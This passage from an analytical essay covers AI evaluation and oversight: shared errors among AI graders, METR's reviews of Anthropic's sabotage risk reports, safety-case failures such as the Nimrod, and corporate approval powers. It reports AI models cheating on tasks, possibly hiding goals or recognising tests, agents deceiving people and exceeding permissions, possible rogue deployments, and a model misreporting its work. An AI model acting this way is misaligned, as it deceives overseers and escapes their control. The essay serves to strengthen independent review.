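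Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They caution that they haven't shown similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without making it worse.

The judges in that experiment date from 2024, but more recent results are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The standard correction for correlated samples divides ten by 1 + 9 × 0.21, so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between AI systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis did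 not account for the judges' shared errors.

A different kind of grader may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised "decision models" from two companies. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, over-literal reading of the rubric or unwritten rules that the human markers followed. A clearer rubric would address only some of these possible causes.

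### Graders that favour their own answers

Researchers first noticed a narrower problem called self-preference, in which language models are biased towards their own output. Goel and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found this bias, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Panickssery and colleagues. A model may give its own answer a high mark because the answer is good, so a test of self-preference has to allow for quality.

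*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures how much AI judges favor their own answers by comparing each judge's ranking with those of the other judges. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favored their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked lowest.

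The other judges aren't neutral either, because each lowers its rivals slightly when it promotes its own answer. With eight candidates, this effect should explain only about an eighth of the gap. Judges also favored their own answers without being told which were theirs, so removing the models' names won't reliably prevent self-preference.

The strength of the bias varies between judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that handle images as well as text. It found relatively strong self-preference in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively little in OpenAI's GPT-4o, both older models now. It also found signs that Qwen-based models favoured one another's outputs. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the bias of the grader it plans to use.

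### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

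IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its work. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. A Claude model was therefore rating Claude's contribution using evidence that Claude had gathered. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company lists the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method among the challenges.

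The 26% depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose 70% of the work belonged at AL3 and 20% at AL4. A grader that wrongly promoted one AL3 task in ten would report 27% at AL4. A consistently generous grader wouldn't by itself produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, so I trust the direction of the trend more than the exact figure. A change in the grader or in what staff and agents record about their work could still account for part of the rise.

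Outsiders could check the Index by drawing 300 of the 15,000 tasks at random and rating them without seeing Claude's verdicts. This would let them estimate the AL4 share to within about 5 percentage points. They should also interview some of the staff who did the work, because written records may leave out how closely a person directed the AI. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded third-party evaluators monitor key metrics such as these.

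METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a related question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public with little evidence for checking METR's conclusions or Anthropic's own account.

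### Reducing shared errors

The easiest remedy is to use a grader from another developer. This should prevent a model from marking its own answers and may reduce shared errors, though the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the reduction will often be small, especially when both models are very capable.

The tester should choose a second grader for the failures it catches that the first one misses, even if it is less accurate overall, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Suppose the first grader misses 20% of failures. If the second also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the two together miss 12%. If the second misses 30% but the correlation is only 0.1, the two together miss about 8%.

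Testers can save money by asking people to read only the records on which two graders disagree. This never reveals failures that both graders missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the records that both passed. Such a sample usually reveals common errors but often misses rare ones. If 1,000 sampled records all prove sound, up to about 0.3% of the passed records could still be failures, or 3,000 in a million.

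Where possible, the tester should check a grader's verdict against facts. The shop's bank records show whether the refund agent paid a customer, regardless of what the agent or grader wrote. Anthropic used a similar check in a study of its programming agent, Claude Code. A model classified each session by type of work, and automatic logs confirmed that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or changing code. A full check would also look for code changes in sessions with other labels, to find any the model had missed. Logs can confirm that code changed, but not that the change was good.

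Reports should give agreement beyond chance as well as raw agreement, because when failures are rare, a grader can match nearly all the correct labels by passing every record. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency, is zero for such a grader. If 5% of records are failures, kappa is about 0.39 for a grader with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate. Kappa changes with the share of failures in the sample, so reports should include the underlying counts.

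Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. They also recommend using those examples to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data, because the best rule depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do. The trusted answers shouldn't come from another AI model, because they may contain the same errors the tester is looking for.

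### Human reviewers share errors too

Defenders of AI graders can reply that human reviewers are no more independent of one another than AI graders are. Colleagues learn from the same manuals and find the same cases difficult. Goel et al. cite a study in which human recruiters preferred applicants with skills like their own. Two people tired from reading records all day might well miss more of the same failures than two AI graders would.

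This is a fair reply, and the tester can check whether it holds for a particular job by giving the same known failures to two people and two AI graders, all working separately, and counting the failures that both members of each pair miss. Suppose each of the four misses 20% of the failures. If the correlation between misses is 0.5 for the two graders, 0.3 for the two people and 0.1 for a person and a grader, the pairs would jointly miss 12%, 8.8% and 5.6%, respectively. The mixed pair would be best in this invented case, but it might not be with other correlations.

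The human reviewer has to reach a verdict before seeing the AI grader's. Radiologists who saw a wrong AI suggestion often followed it, and a reviewer who reads the grader's explanation first may do the same. The test should therefore follow the same order as the real review. If staff will normally see the AI's verdict first, testing people without it will probably underestimate how often the person and the AI both miss an error.

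## Reviewing the safety case adversarially

Someone has to explain why test results justify releasing a system. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this in a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write similar documents. In an adversarial review, people look for the strongest reasons why the safety claim is wrong.

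### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe to fly in these conditions". It then gives evidence, which consists of test results, records and measurements, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. Anything the writers take for granted is an assumption. In a large case, the writers divide the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

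Suppose the developer of the shop's refund agent claims that wrongful refunds will cost the shop less than £20,000 a month. The evidence is 300 clean test runs, which support a failure rate below 1%, and last year's accounts, which show an average refund of £35. At the shop's volume, a 1% failure rate means 500 wrongful refunds a month, which would cost £17,500 at £35 each.

All those figures could be correct and the claim could still be false. People who cheat will probably ask for as much as the agent can pay without approval, which is £200, and 500 refunds of £200 come to £100,000. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. It may contradict the claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or, as here, show that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence.

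| Step in the shop's case | What would defeat it | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of requests lead to a forbidden refund | The developer tuned the agent on the test requests | Records of the tuning, and a run on new requests |
| The average wrongful refund is £35 | Dishonest customers ask for more than honest ones | The size of past fraudulent refunds |
| Next year's customers will resemble last year's | Word spreads that the agent is easy to fool | Repeat claims by the same customers during a trial |
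| Losses will stay below £20,000 a month | The shop lost more than that in a trial month | The accounts for every trial, including abandoned ones |

### How the review proceeds

The reviewers begin by rewriting the case as numbered steps and marking the ones the conclusion depends on. They then list what would defeat each step, preferably before reading the developer's replies to likely objections, because those replies direct attention to problems the developer has already thought of.

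For each important step in the safety case, a named person argues that the step is false, the developer answers, and someone who has not argued either side judges the answer. Choosing challengers who have real doubts helps. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that groups produced more and better solutions when one member truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

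The reviewers next send the developer a list of missing evidence, with a deadline. If the evidence doesn't arrive, they should mark the step as unsupported, even if they suspect it is true.

Some disagreements will remain after this exchange. The review should describe each one and state who holds each position, what evidence would settle it, and whether it could change the conclusion. If four reviewers are satisfied and the fifth expects a serious failure, reporting that "the panel was broadly satisfied" omits the panel's most useful finding.

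Finally, the developer publishes the safety case and the reviewers publish their review. If the developer has revised the case in response, readers also need the review of the first version, because it shows how many mistakes the developer would have left in without outside help.

### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

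The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, according to passages in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. According to extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including hazard H73, the risk of a fire around a duct that carried very hot air. The inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on that duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE had given the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work and they could sign it off.

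BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if BAE is right about the cause, the safety case lacked a proper assessment of a potentially catastrophic hazard.

An open hazard is a defeater that nobody has answered, so the hazards BAE had left open were in effect much of the reviewers' list. But the inquiry found that QinetiQ hadn't read BAE's reports, hadn't established what its own role was, and asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. Nobody had the job of arguing that the aircraft was unsafe, and nobody demanded the missing analysis of H73. The ministry's team later classed the hazard as tolerable, on inadequate grounds. QinetiQ supported the sign-off, so there was no dissent to record.

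QinetiQ worked for the ministry rather than for BAE, which gave it some financial distance from the company whose work it was checking, but this did no good without a proper review. Many of those involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six qualities that the inquiry wanted in "Risk Cases", its proposed replacement for safety cases. They should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Short cases are also easier to challenge, because reviewers are less likely to overlook an unresolved hazard.

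### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, assesses whether the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, defined as acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy.

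The report considers nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model planting a hidden weakness in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Three general claims support the conclusion: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning when it attempts them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a two-month exchange in which METR read the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's ability to work autonomously. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked that Anthropic's employees be able to see the answers.

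One item on the checklist concerned training that might teach a model to hide its thoughts. If developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and cheat anyway. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This was a clear success for the review, since one follow-up question led Anthropic to doubt an assumption that several arguments depended on.

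METR agreed that the risk was low, but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims. Anthropic had argued that a model this limited couldn't conceal its motives while doing something complicated. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal might not be complicated, because training could make it a habit that the model never needs to reason about in writing. For the same reason, Opus 4 might recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals. METR thought these possibilities were unlikely to create a significant risk, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

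An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original ones. One remaining significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR noted that current models could conceivably do either if the company took no precautions.

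METR had few ways to catch a false answer from Anthropic. It interviewed only one employee to check the company's replies, though it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into the new model than into earlier ones.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. But this time METR had two major disagreements with the reasoning.

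Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain". The tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often the model recognised them as artificial or whether it then behaved differently. METR also knew of misbehaviour that suggested the tests might be missing things. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way.

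The other disagreement was about how capable the model was. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible. After following up with these five, Anthropic counted them all as answering no. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them to change their answers.

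Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version in March. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and another that private correspondence had already resolved. For example, the original report based a central argument on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, though other stages of training might produce them too. It was also unclear about which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Both major disagreements remained, probably because settling them would have required new experiments rather than better wording.

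Anthropic privately told METR that one of its own experiments on covert sabotage had flaws and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the February one, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions, as its later agreement for the embedded team at Anthropic does.

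### A survey with too few answers

The same survey was the main evidence in another part of Anthropic's safety reporting, on whether a model could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In May 2026, METR (2026) published the harshest of its three verdicts, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR had by then seen the survey questions. The lowest probability employees could choose for the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result as if they had all put it at 1%. In the survey's title and opening lines, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold, and it put the question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". One of the five employees Anthropic followed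 up with never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

The argument also had problems that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI development if it wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, even if people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, without arguing that AI would automate AI research before those fields.

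METR dropped two of its issues in an updated review because it expected Anthropic to state that one employee hadn't answered directly and to specify that the question allowed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Neither change affected the main gaps.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

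### Redactions and the internal review

When METR reviews a developer's redactions, it describes their scope, says whether it accepts the stated reasons for them, and considers whether they reasonably balance the company's interests and the public's. It also says whether the redacted text is material to any of its disagreements with the report. This last point matters most to outside readers, who can accept a redaction more easily if they know that the disagreement doesn't depend on it.

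In the pilot, METR found the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how its models differed, and Anthropic did. METR also generally accepted the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It added that a redaction attributed to "public safety reasons" also protected operational security, so the stated reason was incomplete.

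These criteria apply only to text that a developer writes and then removes. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included information that Anthropic revealed only in correspondence about Opus 4.6. The section on automated research had no redactions, yet it relied substantially on unpublished evidence. A developer could therefore do well on all four criteria by leaving awkward facts out of the draft. Reviewers should also list the unpublished evidence that influenced them and say whether publishing it would be safe.

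Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the reports, and the company released the team's review of the pilot alongside METR's. The team's members have inside knowledge, but the company they are criticising pays their salaries. METR also received a draft of the team's pilot review early in its own work, which may have helped METR find weak points but makes agreement between the two reviews weaker evidence. The teams could instead exchange drafts only after each had written down its objections.

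### Reviewing an argument or making an assessment

METR distinguishes this work from an independent assessment. In a review, the developer chooses the claim, lists the dangers and supplies most of the evidence, and the reviewer criticises the result. In an assessment, outsiders decide what to ask and build their own case for or against safety. A reviewer may notice that the developer has left out a danger, as METR did with AI that speeds up research without fully automating it, but the review is still organised around the developer's document.

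METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) announced that METR would move towards assessing the risk from each company as a whole, including models used only inside it, and combining the findings into a picture of the industry. Its Frontier Risk Report followed in May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, says that each company received a private report and that the public report is more than 300 pages long.

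METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

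The evidence was broader than in the reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and set eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents from public documents and the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken such drastic steps to gain long-term power.

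These findings are consistent with METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, since a small rogue deployment that the company can shut down is far from a catastrophe. But a reader who saw only "very low risk" would learn much less about how agents behave, and METR could report more because it had chosen the question.

METR calls its report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. It may well be, but METR is judging its own work, and some of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements. An outside assessment is also a safety argument, so reviewers should try to refute it.

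Even ordinary reviews are optional for now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, urges the company to work with third parties on independent assessments.

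### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

In all three reviews, METR faulted the argument but accepted the conclusion. A critic could say that this gives the developer more support than its evidence deserves. Most people will remember that METR agreed, and the company can truthfully say so. In its account of tests on a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic says that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion" about automated research. A reader can't tell from that sentence alone how likely METR's tests were to find a problem.

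Withholding the conclusion would have been worse, because if METR had published only its criticisms, many readers would have wrongly inferred that it thought Opus 4.6 was dangerous. METR was also open about where its confidence came from.

The criticism is much stronger when someone has to decide whether to release a model, because part of METR's confidence came from what happened after release. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a weak safety case multiplies the odds by 0.8. The chance falls to about 17%. Months of public use without a serious incident then multiply the odds by 0.1, and the chance falls to about 2%. A reviewer writing then can agree that the risk is low, but on release day the same safety case would have left it at 17%. A good record in use can also mislead when the danger is rare or takes time to appear, as happened with the Nimrod.

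METR's grading makes the problem harder to see. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so even a very bad argument can receive no critical marks if METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. None of the three reviews contains a critical mark. METR acknowledges that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information about automated research, and would have marked some issues as critical if the answers had fallen short.

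Reviewers could avoid this by giving two verdicts, one on whether the developer's case establishes the claim and one on whether they believe the claim, listing any reasons beyond the developer's case. For the section on automated research, the first verdict would have been "no" and the second "yes, because of our own tests and months of public use". Both should appear in the first paragraph of the review, and the reviewers' agreement with the developer should bar the developer from quoting the second without the first.

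## Giving someone the power to refuse approval

Suppose the refund agent's tester finds forbidden payments in 1.4% of requests, above the shop's limit of 1%, and the shop has already advertised a Monday launch. The test result doesn't determine whether the shop should postpone the launch, reduce the amount the agent can pay or accept the extra losses. Whoever holds the sign-off role makes that choice. If the tester also had to make it, the launch date could influence how they scored the runs.

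### What the decision needs

The shop should write its launch rule before any results arrive, including what happens if the agent fails to meet the threshold. For example, the rule could allow a full launch if the failure rate is below 1% and otherwise cap payments at £50 until a retest. The person deciding would then have an alternative to cancelling the launch.

Refusal should be the default. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice. Engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe.

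The person deciding on approval needs the tester's own report, including any dissent, and a chance to question the people who wrote it. If the launch manager shortens the report to one page, the launch manager makes much of the decision by choosing what to include.

The decider also shouldn't need anyone's consent to refuse, and the manager whose launch a refusal delays shouldn't control the decider's pay or next job. Someone more senior may still have good reason to overrule a refusal. At 1.4%, the shop would pay about 200 more forbidden refunds a month than planned, which it might accept to launch before Christmas. But whoever overrules the refusal should write down the reason, sign it and send it to both the board and the tester. If the losses turn out much larger, the board and the tester can then see who accepted them and why.

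### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA doesn't check every part of a new airliner itself. It authorised Boeing to select employees who could approve much of the design on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them. Boeing still paid these employees, and its managers controlled their careers. The House Transportation Committee (2020) called this an inherent conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

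The crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The FAA had left approval of the software's safety assessment to Boeing. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew this, and none told the FAA.

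Boeing later let MCAS act at low speeds and move the tail much further. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly, as happened on both flights. In 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked about this weakness. According to AirInsight (2020), Boeing either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or addressed them inadequately. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual didn't know how powerful it had become.

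WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 Max, written by its Democratic staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts. So even if the FAA had taken every approval back from Boeing, the FAA's engineers might still have lacked the power to refuse approval.

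### The case for delegation

The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that working without delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any visiting inspector could. US passenger airlines had an excellent safety record while delegation was in place, with only one passenger killed in accidents in the ten years before the MAX was grounded. In its reply to the House report, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the FAA said its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs".

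These are good reasons to delegate most approvals, but the staffing estimate assumes that the FAA would take back all of them. The FAA could let Boeing approve galley fittings while keeping approval of software that can move the tail. More staff would not have been enough if Boeing had still withheld the simulator result.

Congress took roughly this approach in a law it passed in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and assign advisers whom those employees can contact directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS and may not interfere with those employees' work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical new feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection and stopped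 the FAA from paying its staff bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work in a way that made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay. After three years of legal protection, the people who give approval were still not fully independent of those who decide their promotions.

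### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers give outsiders even less say over approval than Boeing did, because for the most part no regulator has the power to approve or refuse their systems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out that the framework doesn't name the advisory group's members, so outsiders can't check whether any of them are also responsible for meeting a launch date.

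The board committee is further from the business. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named four non-employee directors as its members, with Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as chair. The committee can delay a release, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt one even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. These powers give it real authority to refuse, but company leaders brief it on safety tests, so much of its evidence comes from the people whose decisions it oversees. Transluce's plan to send its full findings straight to the committee would give it another source.

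OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. A firmer rule would list the decisions that must go to the group.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its safety policy. Before 2026, the policy gave that officer and the chief executive the final decision on a model's safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under the current policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal" risk. This is the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already create. They suggest that Anthropic could also require board approval for every model above a certain capability.

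According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust can request outside reviews and, since April, has also had the power to approve the choice of reviewers. The company has also widened its channels for reporting breaches of the policy and updated its rules against retaliation.

Neither company gives an outside tester a veto. If METR published a damning report about Claude, Anthropic could still release the model the next day. The White House Accord doesn't change this, because it is voluntary. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act, but developers don't need its approval before release.

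### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in 2026. It still commits to keeping its existing protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons, whatever its competitors do, but it now presents many stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing its models, as recommendations for the whole industry.

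Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real but also doubt that Anthropic would have kept its old promise. A footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, so the promise was always conditional. Williams and Freund were critical at first but concluded that admitting the limits of a promise is better than retaining one that the company wouldn't follow.

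The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The decision relied heavily on the survey of 16 employees that METR later criticised. Two weeks after the announcement, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a much more demanding one.

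Anthropic's rule change shows how little a company's own rule can bind it, because the people who would have had to refuse a later model under the old threshold could no longer apply it. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the rule to get a model through, since it had already approved Opus 4.6 under the old one. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a company with no safety policy has the same freedom.

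Anthropic can point to costly decisions in the other direction. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers a critic by listing several, including the delayed release of Mythos. A delay is easier than a pause, since the company keeps the model and eventually sells it. Still, the delay cost Anthropic something, and no law required it. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally judge whether safety arguments are good enough, and do so for all the leading developers at once. That would remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite.

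### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reports its work to users. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

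This is the best public evidence that internal refusal can work. OpenAI gave up the release because of how the model behaved in OpenAI's own tests, and nobody outside the company had ordered it to. The news came the day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful.

But OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, so releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been commercially risky as well as dangerous. Outsiders can't infer much from that refusal about what the company would do under less scrutiny, with a rival about to overtake it. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The press accounts don't identify who refused, the two evaluations or the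 pass mark.

The missing pass mark became more important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems close to one of the reasons for rejecting 6.1. The new model may be much better than 6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than 6, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard. If OpenAI had published its rule before September, readers could tell which.

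### Fifty approvals in a row

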